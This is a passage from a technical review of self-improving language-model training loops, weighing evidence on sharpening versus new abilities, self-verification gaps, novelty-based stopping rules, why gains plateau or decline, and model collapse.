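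These experiments don't justify the word "requires". Neither ran a loop that met all three requirements, or compared such a loop with one that lacked any of them. J-Zero is a partial counterexample because it improved for ten rounds with fixed-size models and without searching for documents.

The capacity requirement is nearly true by definition for endless improvement, because a finite model can't absorb unlimited structure. But it doesn't predict when a particular model will reach its limit. The paper also requires learnable information to rise every round, which seems too strong. A loop could keep improving on a constant amount if the structure were new each time, though measuring each round separately can't show whether it is. Liu and colleagues caution that the measure is recent and can't replace accuracy, since some structure in the data may be useless for the task.

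### Sharpening

A more modest account is that closed loops mostly make a model more likely to give answers it already scores highly. Audrey Huang and colleagues called this "sharpening" in a 2024 paper.

Suppose a model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. One way to sharpen these probabilities is to raise each to the fourth power and rescale the results so they add up to 100%. A then rises to 87%, while B falls to 11% and C to 2%.

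If A is right, sharpening raises the success rate from 50% to 87%, although the model has learned nothing new about the question. If B is right, sharpening lowers the success rate from 30% to 11%, and the chance that eight tries include a right answer falls from 94% to 61%.

When a model grades its own answers, the loop's success depends on whether the answer it grades highest is right. Sharpening, which trains the model to give that answer more often, can't produce an answer that the model never gives, but it can still be very useful because most users ask once and see one answer.

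### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The usual test for sharpening is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If training has only made existing solutions more frequent, the original model should catch up with the trained one as $k$ grows.

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that, given hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original models solved more problems than the same models after reinforcement learning on checked answers. The trained models solved hardly any problems that the originals could not. One reason, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), is that the model always fails the problems that most need new ways of reasoning, so those problems provide no training signal.

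Some of the newer evidence for this view is weak. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model's single most likely answer got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 tries, but its tries were right 23.5% of the time on average, so the problems were already within its reach. In *What Broke & Why*, a model's pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after reinforcement learning, a difference of one problem out of 30.

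The most thorough recent comparison comes from Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, who tested 20 published models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights against the models they started from. Each model answered every problem eight times within a fixed length limit. Yang then split the change in single-try accuracy into three parts:

- finishing, where the trained model more often reaches an answer before the limit
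- reliability, where it is right more often once it finishes
- reach, where it solves problems that the original finished all eight times and always got wrong, minus the reverse.

Under short length limits, 82% of the change came from models finishing their answers, and the original models closed most of that gap when given longer limits. When the limits were long enough, the gains came mainly from reliability. Solving problems that the original models could not solve never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the solutions.

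Eight tries is a lenient test of whether a problem is new to a model, because a model that solves a problem one time in twenty will miss it eight times in a row 66% of the time. This leniency would inflate the reach figure, so the fact that it is still small is more convincing. However, all 20 models were built from models that already wrote long chains of reasoning, and they were trained mainly on competition mathematics. Training may have had less to add to them than to a model that starts with little skill at a task.

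*AuXSpec* (2026) is the best recent evidence that a closed loop can teach a model something new. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. With up to 256 tries per problem, the final model solved 96.3% of the test problems and the fine-tuned one solved 85.7%. The final model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned one didn't, and missed one that the fine-tuned one solved. The final model needed only eight tries per problem to beat the fine-tuned model's score with 256.

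The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256, though partly because the better model had few problems left to solve. Also, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average would fail all 256 tries 77% of the time. So the fine-tuned model may have had a very small chance of solving some of the 33 problems.

Long training may matter too. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that their ProRL method expanded the set of problems a model could solve. But when Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, on physics at its own length limit, the whole gain came from finishing more answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* argues that short training brings out existing ability and longer training can modestly improve reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still under debate.

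Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so strictly speaking, training never adds a solution. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, it will find the whole solution about once in ten billion tries. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will find the solution about one time in three. Formally that is sharpening, but the original model could not have produced the solution in a realistic number of tries. For practical purposes it is a new ability, and a proposer that supplies the easier problems could help create it.

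### Knights, knaves and true answers

Nearly all these experiments used a checker that had the right answers, but a strictly closed loop has no such checker. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this hurts performance by training the same models on their own verdicts and on true answers.

They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth (a knight) or always lies (a knave). Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ann were a knave, Ben would be a knight, and his statement would make Ann a knight too, which is a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. Each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations, which makes difficulty easy to control.

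The models were from Google's Gemma 3 family. For each puzzle, the model wrote eight answers and then judged each one 16 times. In the standard setting, the loop labeled an answer right or wrong if at least 60% of the verdicts agreed, and discarded the other answers. The model then trained to prefer the answers it had judged right. Training mostly used puzzles with two or three people, while the test puzzles had two to eight.

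The researchers also tried three more elaborate versions. In the first, the model criticized its answers in writing and then revised them. The second repeated the loop on the same puzzles, and the third moved on to puzzles with four or five people. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that the model with 4 billion weights solved.

| Training | Rounds | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
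|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Own verdicts | 1 | 70.9 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Own verdicts, with revision | 1 | 75.8 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| Own verdicts, same puzzles | 3 | 75.2 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Own verdicts, then harder puzzles | 2 | 76.2 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| True answers | 1 | 78.4 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| True answers, then harder puzzles | 2 | 84.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |
| Own verdicts, then true answers on harder puzzles | 2 | 80.8 | 29.8 | 53.3 |

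The paper reports a gap of 8 to 13 points between training a model on its own verdicts and training it on true answers. The 13-point figure overstates the difference because it compares one round of self-training with two rounds of training on true answers. With equal rounds, the gap is 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 after two. In both cases, self-training produced about 62% of the improvement that training on true answers did.

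Even that slightly favors the closed loop, because the table shows its best setting. Its second-round score on the harder puzzles ranged from 40.1% to 44.8% depending on how many verdicts had to agree, and someone without the true answers wouldn't have known which setting to choose.

The order of training also mattered. A round on the model's own verdicts followed by one on true answers did as well as two rounds on true answers. In the reverse order, the model reached at most 48.0%, up from 46.6% after the first round. These results suggest that if true answers are scarce, it is better to save them until self-training stops improving the model.

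### Why the smallest model failed to gain

The 12-billion-weight model did much better on its own. It rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with revision, which is 87% of the gain from one round of training on true answers (53.6%). But a second round on true answers might have widened the gap, since it gave the 4-billion-weight model almost seven more points.

The 1-billion-parameter model started at 7.8%. Its score rose to 12.5% with true answers, but ended between 5.6% and 8.4% with its own verdicts, depending on the setting, and stayed at 7.8% with revision.

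Verifier tests on 50 right and 50 wrong answers help explain this. The smallest model accepted 16 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information. The 4-billion-weight model accepted 26 right answers and 21 wrong ones. The smallest model's more basic problem seems to be that it accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, although Qi and colleagues emphasise that it rejected too many right ones.

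After one round of training, the 4-billion-weight model accepted 31 right answers and only 9 wrong ones. Its judgement had improved along with its answers, even though the loop trained only the answers. Liu and colleagues call for judgement to keep pace with answers in this way, and here it did because one model filled both roles.

The gains still look like sharpening. Over three rounds, the 4-billion-weight model's single-try accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 tries rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH-500, single-try accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.3% and the 32-try figure from 93.8% to 94.0%. The paper doesn't give 32-try figures for the oracle-trained model, so it's unclear whether training on true answers helped that model solve new problems or only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

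Other models and tasks gained less. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 17.3% to 19.4% on the puzzles when trained with its own verdicts, but to 30.6% when trained with true answers. When the 4-billion-weight Gemma model trained on a broad set of mathematics questions instead of puzzles, it gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on a grade-school test. How much of the benefit of true answers a closed loop can recover therefore depends heavily on how well the model can check the kind of answer the task requires.

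### Adding documents or human examples

A loop can take in outside information without anyone scoring its attempts. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives its proposer a document from a large collection. The proposer writes a question whose answer is in the document, and the solver has to answer it without seeing the document. The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, much as in R-Zero. But the answer key comes from the document, so a common mistake by the solver can't become the pseudo-label.

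*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* adds human examples to R-Zero and calls the result R-Few. Before writing a question, the proposer sees zero to five examples from a pool of human-written questions. The solver trains on the new and human-written questions that it answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time. "Few" refers to the number of examples the proposer sees at once, but the whole pool contains about 2,300 or 11,600 examples, which is 1% or 5% of a set of 232,000.

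The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning for two base models.

| Training | Outside information | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
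| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Loops that used documents or examples scored about one to three points higher than R-Zero, a useful gain but smaller than the four to six points R-Zero gained by itself. Absolute Zero also shows that the type of outside information matters. Its interpreter is the most reliable verifier in the table, but it checks only code, and the loop did worse than R-Zero on these tests. The scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE come from the SPICE paper rather than from the same runs as the others, so differences of a point mean little.

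The human examples may have helped by steering the proposer as well as by adding knowledge. In the first 50 steps of R-Zero, a measure of question variety fell from 35 to below 20. The measure later rose, but mainly because the questions had become much longer. R-Few's questions stayed steady in both length and variety. Examples from one subject tended to help most in that subject, which gives developers some control over what the model gets better at.

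It is unclear how much of R-Few's gain needed the loop. Leaving the proposer untrained lowers the mathematics average from 71.0 to 68.0. But the paper doesn't train a solver only on the same 11,600 examples, or measure separately the effects of showing them to the proposer and using them to train the solver.

SPICE is also relevant to the claim that a loop must actively search for information. Liu and colleagues criticise SPICE for drawing on a fixed collection instead of choosing documents according to the solver's failures. It still beat both loops without documents, so access to a fixed collection can help, at least for a while.

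### A simulation with and without true data

Zenil and colleagues compare closed and open loops in a simulation where the learner must identify which of 11,250 possible rules produced a string of zeros and ones. The learner starts with the first eight bits. In each of 14 cycles, it adds one more bit to its evidence and selects the rules that fit.

The closed loop fills in the next bit with its own best guess. A second loop receives the true value of a random bit. A third selects the bit on which its leading candidate rules differ most and receives its true value. Each loop then predicts 64 more bits for each of 48 target rules.

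| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on further bits | Rules recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true value, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true value, where candidates disagree most | 100% | 100% |

All three loops were perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so the closed loop's consistency with its own evidence did not reveal that it was failing. Choosing which bit to ask for also helped, reducing the average time to find the rule from 7.25 cycles to 5.04, which gives some support to active search.

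The paper's "verifier" supplies new, true bits rather than judging the learner's answers. Eight bits can take only 256 values, so on average about 44 of the 11,250 rules fit any given eight-bit start. The learner couldn't work out which of those was right by reasoning alone. The closed loop's failure therefore almost follows from counting alone, and it isn't evidence about tasks where the model already has the information but hasn't worked out the consequences.

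In a separate experiment in the same paper, the researchers kept the learner's evidence fixed at 16 bits while letting it search longer and longer rules. With the largest search, averaging over all the rules that fit the evidence predicted 74.8% of further bits correctly, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same bits. More computation helped without any new data. However, the search had a large advantage because its candidate rules included the true one.

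### Do the broader conclusions follow?

Zenil and colleagues conclude from these results and a good deal of theory that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", by which they mean building explicit structures, such as programs, equations or causal models, and testing them against something independent. Part of their argument is sound, since training a model on more generated text doesn't by itself make it better, and a loop in which the model judges its own output can make it more consistent without making it more accurate.

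A model can improve by using its own judgements. The 4-billion-weight Gemma model went from 31.0% to 44.8% this way, measured against true answers it never saw. This refutes the stronger reading of the paper's claim, that such improvement is impossible, but not the more careful claim, which concerns sustained improvement across changing subjects. Two or three rounds on one kind of puzzle can't settle that.

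The simulation doesn't support the symbolic part of the conclusion either. All three loops searched the same explicit list of rules and differed only in where their new bits came from, so the result is evidence that outside data matters. Showing that symbolic search is necessary would require comparing symbolic and purely neural learners on the same data. The paper also tests 26 language models on predicting strings of digits, but that test doesn't measure whether they can improve themselves.

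A loop could also rely more and more on its own data and still be corrected, provided that the share of outside data doesn't fall too fast. In a simplified setting from the same paper, each round mixes a share $\alpha_t$ of true data with the model's own output, and the error after $t$ rounds is the original error multiplied by all the factors $(1-\alpha_s)$ so far. If the share shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error falls toward zero. If it shrinks as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

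The claim that self-improvement is "not near" depends on how far current systems are from symbolic model synthesis. Zenil and colleagues define this by what a system does, so a neural network can qualify, and they say the frontier systems Fable and Astra already include some of it. A coding agent that writes a program, runs it against independent tests and keeps the versions that pass comes close to meeting the definition, so the paper has little basis for saying how far away self-improvement is.

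## Why do most loops stop improving after a few rounds?

Papers on self-evolving agents typically report two to five rounds, which is often too few to show how a loop ends. The loop might converge, meaning that further rounds would leave the agent unchanged, whether it is the best possible agent for the task or a poor one. For example, if a solver always answers 46 to the counting problem, that answer wins every vote, so voting never corrects it. The scores might instead plateau while the agent keeps changing, or they might rise and then fall, leaving an agent that is worse than some of its predecessors. A flat score in round five doesn't show which of these is happening.

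### Scores round by round

In the longest comparison, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with six loops for 15 rounds each. Three were STaR, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. The others were the earlier self-play method SPIN; *R-Diverse* (2026), which tries to keep its questions varied; and a plain loop that doesn't select tasks or shape rewards. The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics.

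| Loop | Best accuracy | Round of the peak | Accuracy after round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 43.0 | 4 | 28.9 |
| STaR | 45.4 | 9 | 36.4 |
| SPIN | 47.6 | 7 | 37.4 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3 | 9 | 41.6 |
| R-Zero | 48.7 | 9 | 44.3 |
| *R-Diverse* | 49.9 | 8 | 45.5 |

Scores in all six loops rose and then fell, dropping an average of eight points from their peak by round 15. A study that stopped at round three would have missed the fall in every case. The plain loop did worst, even though it scored answers against known correct ones. Wang and colleagues call the plain loop R-Zero in one place, but R-Zero's own run peaked in round nine. These scores aren't comparable with the same paper's MATH-500 results, where the model gets 68% before any training.

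Other loops, including the search agents in *Dr. Zero*, seem to plateau. *MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains models that read images. A proposer describes a picture and writes questions about it, a coder writes a program that draws the picture, and a solver answers the questions.

| Loop and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
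| Dr. Zero, 3 billion weights | – | 30.4 | 31.9 | 32.6 | – | – |
| Dr. Zero, 7 billion weights | – | 36.6 | 37.2 | 36.0 | – | – |
| MM-Zero, MiMo-VL-7B | 50.9 | 55.2 | 56.1 | 56.0 | – | – |
| MM-Zero, Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.7 | 53.0 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 54.2 | 54.5 |

Dr. Zero's larger model lost 1.2 points in round three, but this is weak evidence of a real decline. About half of the loss comes from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions, where the agent got five fewer right. Part of the plateau may also be due to an engineering fault, because the most common training failure was a mismatch in token IDs between turns, which affected the larger model more often.

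Li and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model gained 2.3 points in the first round and only 0.4 in the last two together, though it was still improving in round five, as they emphasise. (Their text gives 56.6% for round five, but the ten scores in their table average 54.5%.) A 4-billion-weight model made essentially all its gains in the first round. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports a similar curve for its own method, which stopped improving after the third of six rounds. The paper attributes this to self-play of this kind being a form of imitation, which has an upper limit.

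Rounds are a poor unit for comparing loops because the amount of training in a round varies between papers. R-Zero's solver trains for 15 steps per round and MM-Zero's for 20, while Dr. Zero's solvers made most of their progress within about 50 steps. "A few rounds" can therefore mean fewer than a hundred steps.

### How much of a round is new?

One explanation for the slowdown is that each round's data increasingly repeats the previous round's. Wang and colleagues measure this with what they call "learnable information gain", although "round-to-round novelty" is a more accurate name.

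After each round, they take all the questions and answers it produced and fine-tune a fresh copy of Pythia-160M, a very small language model, on that text. They then measure how badly this model predicts the next round's text, using the average of minus the log-probability per token, and subtract the same average for the round it trained on:

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

Here $D_t$ is the data from round $t$, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the small model's average prediction loss. If the new text is as easy to predict as the old, $C_t$ is zero.

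Let $p_t$ be the distribution of text in round $t$, and $P$ the small model's distribution. As in the imitation argument of Zenil and colleagues, the average cost of predicting text from $p_t$ with $P$ is the text's own randomness, or entropy $H(p_t)$, plus a divergence $\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, P)$ for the mismatch. Therefore

$$C_t = \left[H(p_t) + \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, P)\right] - \left[H(p_{t-1}) + \text{KL}(p_{t-1} \,\|\, P)\right]$$

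If the small model fits the last round exactly, $P = p_{t-1}$ and the final divergence is zero. This leaves

$$C_t = \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})$$

So novelty is how far the text's distribution has moved since the last round, plus the change in its randomness. A real proxy never fits the text exactly, but if two rounds have the same distribution, the proxy's errors cancel and $C_t$ is still zero.

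But a novelty score of zero does not prove that two rounds are the same. Suppose last round's questions were half algebra and half geometry, and treat each question as a single symbol. A model that has learned this mix needs one bit to encode either kind. If the next round is 90% algebra, the average is still one bit, so the novelty is zero. The divergence between the rounds is 0.53 bits, but the entropy has fallen by the same amount. The reverse change, from 90% algebra to an even mix, gives a novelty of 1.27 bits. The score therefore responds to added variety, but a loss of variety can cancel out the divergence or even make the score negative. This makes the score useful for detecting loops that are becoming repetitive, but hard to interpret as an amount of information.

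### Stopping when novelty runs out

Wang and colleagues' method, ATRI, uses the measure in two ways. Within a round, it multiplies each question's or answer's advantage by how far its value on the measure exceeds the last round's average, and gives no weight to anything at or below that average. It also stops training when $C_t$ stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

ATRI raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 53.6, compared with 52.6 for R-Diverse and 48.9 for R-Zero. With the 8-billion-parameter version, ATRI reached 58.9, R-Diverse 56.5 and R-Zero 54.7. These are averages over five training runs, which varied by less than half a point.

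Most of the gain from ATRI's two parts came from the stopping rule. On the smaller model, the same loop scored 50.2 with neither part, 51.3 with only the weighting and 52.5 with only the stopping rule. The loop with neither part was already 1.2 points ahead of R-Zero, so the two parts account for about 3.4 points of ATRI's 4.6-point lead.

The stopping rule also worked on the six loops in the first table. Novelty dropped below the threshold one to four rounds before each loop's accuracy peaked. Stopping by the rule would have given an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after round 15 and 47.1% at the best possible checkpoint. A more ordinary rule did slightly better, with 47.0%. It tests each round's model on held-out problems, stops once accuracy has failed to improve for two rounds, and returns the best model. The novelty rule is therefore most useful when nobody has a set of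 problems with reliable answers. It adds about 2% to the computation in each round for an 8-billion-weight model.

### Random noise is also new

A round of random characters would score extremely high on novelty, because nothing in the previous round helps to predict it. But it would have almost no epiplexity, which counts only structure that a model can learn. The name "learnable information gain" is therefore misleading, since the measure tests whether the small model has already learned the text but not whether any model could.

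In ATRI, the reward limits the damage because the vote still decides whether an answer becomes more or less probable, while novelty changes the size of the update. The proposer has less protection, since an ambiguous question can already earn the highest uncertainty reward and odd wording would then give it extra weight.

Text can also be new without requiring new skills. *R-Diverse* describes loops that reword the same reasoning, or cycle between types of question from round to round. Since $C_t$ compares each round only with the one before, a loop that alternated between algebra and geometry could keep appearing novel indefinitely. Wang and colleagues rule out some simpler problems by matching text lengths and standardising formatting, after which the rule still gave the same stopping round in 93% of trials. But those controls would not detect a familiar question in new words.

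Their experiments show that novelty isn't enough. In one run, they switched from mathematics to programming but kept the small model fitted to mathematics. The programming data continued to look new, and the alarm came two rounds after accuracy peaked. When they refitted the small model to the first programming round, the alarm came one round before the peak.

They needed a second measure to choose useful outside data once the loop had stopped. They fitted one small model to the solver's correct answers and another to its wrong ones, then looked for problems that the second model predicted better, since these resemble the solver's failures. This comparison should also be less vulnerable to noise, because random text is about equally hard for both models to predict. Choosing problems this way beat choosing by novelty alone for every number of added problems they tried, and using both criteria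 worked best with 1,500 or more. Adding outside data raised the mathematics average from 53.6 to 55.7.

### When filtering leads to the best solver

A theory of why these loops stop improving should first explain why they improve at all. *RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simplified version of STaR converges to a perfect solver. Its smallest example has two reasoning steps with two options each, and a wrong first step followed by a wrong second step still reaches the right answer because the errors cancel.

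Suppose the model gets each step right 60% of the time. Both steps are right in 36% of attempts and both are wrong in 16%, so the loop keeps 52% of attempts. Of those, 69% (36/52) have the right steps. If the model learns these proportions exactly, its accuracy per step rises from 60% to 69%. Each round squares the odds of a right step, so further rounds raise accuracy to 84%, 96% and 99.8%. Faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer disappears even though no one checks the steps.

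The general theorem allows any number of steps and options. The model must do better than guessing at every step, or at all but one. If it is guessing at two or more steps, the theory predicts no progress, because the final answer no longer reveals which choices were right. The proof also assumes that:

- the loop knows the correct final answers
- training reproduces the proportions in the kept attempts exactly
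- each step depends only on the step before it.

Chang and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 and two other small models on short tasks such as converting numbers to binary. The results roughly followed the predicted curves, though the models learned faster than predicted because they gave extra probability to the most common steps. The test conditions favoured the theory because the researchers retrained the models from scratch to have the right starting accuracy, hid all earlier steps from them, and allowed only valid outputs.

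The rule about earlier steps is particularly important because an ordinary language model has access to the whole question while it writes the last step. In the two-step example, it could learn which final answer belongs to each question and ignore the step in between. After one round, it would get every training answer right, so the filter would keep every solution, including the 31% with wrong steps, and the data would stop changing. Training would have converged, but the solver would probably fail on new questions that need the missing step.

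### Why gains shrink

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the generation-verification gap. It compares the answers a model normally gives with the best answers it can pick from several tries. It measures quality by uncertainty, the negative log-probability the model gives to its own answer, so lower values are better.

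Let $U_s$ be the uncertainty of the solver's ordinary answers and $U_v$ that of the answers it selects, so the gap is $G = U_s - U_v$. The theory assumes that the gap drives both down, with the solver improving faster:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta(kG - b), \qquad \alpha > \beta$$

Here $t$ is the number of passes through the training data, and $\alpha$, $\beta$, $k$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap shrinks exponentially towards a final value $G_\infty = b/k$. The solver's total improvement is

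$$U_s(0) - U_s(\infty) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - \beta}\,(G_0 - G_\infty)$$

where $G_0$ is the starting gap. If the verifier never improves, $\beta$ is zero and the solver gains only what the gap loses. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the solver gains twice that much. So the limit depends on whether the verifier keeps improving, which fits the benefit J-Zero got from retraining its judge.

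Sun and colleagues fitted this curve to ten passes of self-training on mathematics, and it explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. For one small base model, the fitted rate implies that half the improvement comes within three passes and 91% within ten. Accuracy also rose, with Phi-4-mini going from 30.3% to 45.1% on the competition problems it trained on.

However, a good fit to uncertainty is limited evidence about ability, because a model also becomes less uncertain when it becomes confidently wrong. The fit also doesn't show that the gap causes the improvement, since many processes that level off look roughly exponential.

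The theory also predicts that a fixed amount of outside data should help about equally whenever it is added. Phi-4-mini's final scores were within a point of each other whether answers from the much larger DeepSeek-V3 were added early, evenly or late. Llama-3.2-3B, however, scored 2.2 points higher on competition problems with an early schedule than with a late one. Qi and colleagues' puzzle experiment is a stronger counterexample, since true answers helped much more after a round of self-training than before it. But their second round also used harder puzzles, so timing and difficulty changed together.

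### When to start with easy tasks

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, explain the slowdown by counting how many answers survive the filter. Their loop asks $n$ questions per round, keeps the correct answers and fine-tunes on them. A better model gets more answers right, so it has more examples to learn from in the next round. Without some smaller corrections, their guarantee has the form

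$$x_{t+1} \ge 1 - \frac{c}{\sqrt{x_t}}$$

where $x_t$ is accuracy before the round and $c$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $c = 0.2$ and a starting accuracy of 30%, the guaranteed accuracy rises to 63%, 75% and 77%, then stays there. The feedback weakens because going from 30% to 60% doubles the number of examples, while going from 75% to 77% adds hardly any. Asking four times as many questions halves $c$ and raises the plateau to 89%. A model that starts below about 4% has no useful guarantee, because it produces too few correct answers to learn from.

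The formula gives a lower bound, so the real accuracy could keep rising after the guarantee levels off. In the experiments, though, improvement depended on budget and difficulty in much the same way as in the formula. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Qwen3-8B rose from 27.5% to 30.7% in three rounds with 2,400 questions per round, but fell to 23.5% with 600. The starting score is oddly low, given that Wang and colleagues report 88% for a smaller Qwen3 model on the same test, so the absolute numbers may not carry over to other set-ups. On easy problems from a different set, a small Llama model rose from 18.9% to 36.1%, with almost all of the gain in the first round. Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on the same problems.

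The same argument suggests starting with easy tasks. In a mixture of easy and hard questions, the model initially gets few of the hard ones right, so many of the questions teach it nothing. Practising on easy questions first can make it good enough to learn from the harder ones. But if the next level is much harder, the model will again get too few answers right, and if the levels are almost the same, their order hardly matters. In theory, starting with easy tasks therefore helps most when difficulty rises in moderate steps, there are enough questions and the model has some initial ability. In an experiment on finding shortest paths through graphs, starting with easy tasks usually began to beat a fixed mixture at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

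Liu, Dong and colleagues also compared partial and complete easy-to-hard schedules on ten types of mathematics problem. A complete schedule used only easy questions in the first round, medium ones in the second and hard ones in the third. It worked best for only one type and did worse than a fixed mixture for four. On long sums and differences, a mostly staged schedule beat the mixture by 17 points and a complete one by 11. On finding the nearest whole number to a root, a partly staged schedule gained 2.5 points, but a complete one lost 6.6. These results probably overstate how much order usually matters, because the comparison leaves out types where order changed the score by less than a point.

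A proposer trained to produce questions with a 50% success rate creates a similar progression by itself, since its questions must get harder as the solver improves. But the theory assumes that the verifier remains reliable on hard questions. In R-Zero, the pseudo-labels became less accurate as the questions got harder, so a larger share of the solver's training examples had wrong answers.

### Why the theories miss the fall

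None of these theories predicts that a steadily improving loop will peak and get worse. In Chang and colleagues' theorem about STaR, the solver improves every round, but in Wang and colleagues' runs, STaR lost nine points after its peak. Sun and colleagues' curve can only level off. The lower bound from Liu, Dong and colleagues allows a decline but doesn't predict when one will happen. To predict a peak, a theory needs to include something that gets worse as training continues.

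One possible reason is that the tasks become less varied. When Li and colleagues removed their reward for different kinds of picture, average accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% in the first round, then fell to 51.3% in the second and 49.4% in the third. They inspected ten samples from each of the later rounds, and these increasingly showed a few simple types, such as histograms, which the coder could draw reliably. Even the score on a chart-reading test fell, from 76.6% to 68.8%. The full system, which kept the reward, did not decline over the same three rounds.

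The solver's answers can lose variety too. In Wang and colleagues' plain loop, the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 at the peak to 1.4 in round 15. The share of problems solved at least once in eight tries fell from 75.4% to 55.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to self-distillation, in which a model with nothing new to learn trains on the solutions it already tends to produce and loses the rarer ones.

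Sharpening explains the loss of variety better than the loss of accuracy. It should raise single-try accuracy on problems where the likeliest answer is right, but overall accuracy fell from 43.0% to 28.9%. The loop scored answers against known correct ones, so a common wrong answer could not have become the pseudo-label and caused the drop. The formal argument is also about fine-tuning and applies only approximately to reinforcement learning.

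*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports a similar collapse in a simpler setting, where programming tasks came from a fixed distribution and a program graded the answers. Models with 3 and 7 billion weights trained in ten successive blocks of 20 steps. Their accuracy peaked within tens of steps and then fell, sometimes almost to zero. A single run with a model from another family peaked at 32.8% and ended at zero. The loop had no proposer and no majority vote, so a deteriorating proposer or a mistaken vote can't explain the collapse. Lin attributes it to over-optimisation on the fixed tasks, but penalties for moving too far from earlier versions of the model did not prevent it. Group-relative scoring with early stopping improved two of three runs, but the third still collapsed in its final block.

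## How do errors grow when a model trains on its own output?

When a model trains on its own output, unusual answers can drop out of the training data from round to round, so the model loses variety. Common mistakes can also become more common with each round because the model's own votes reward them.

### How rare answers disappear

Suppose 1% of a model's solutions use some unusual method. A sample of 100 solutions has about a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of containing none of them. If the next model learns only from that sample, it won't use the method, and neither will any model that learns from its output. If the method survives, its share may be 1%, 2% or 3%, depending on luck, and the next sample changes it again.

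*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) named this process "model collapse". In early collapse the model loses the rare cases, and in late collapse its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. In the paper's simplest case, each model reproduces its sample exactly and each new sample replaces the last. One type of answer eventually takes over. Each type's chance of doing so equals its original share, so the 1% method has a 99% chance of dying out.

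One experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and text from Wikipedia. Training on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. When each later model trained only on text from the one before, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points over nine generations. When a random 10% of the original data was kept, performance got only slightly worse. Those runs also trained for twice as many passes, so the real data may not explain all of the difference. The models also generated their text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so reduces variety before the next model trains on it.

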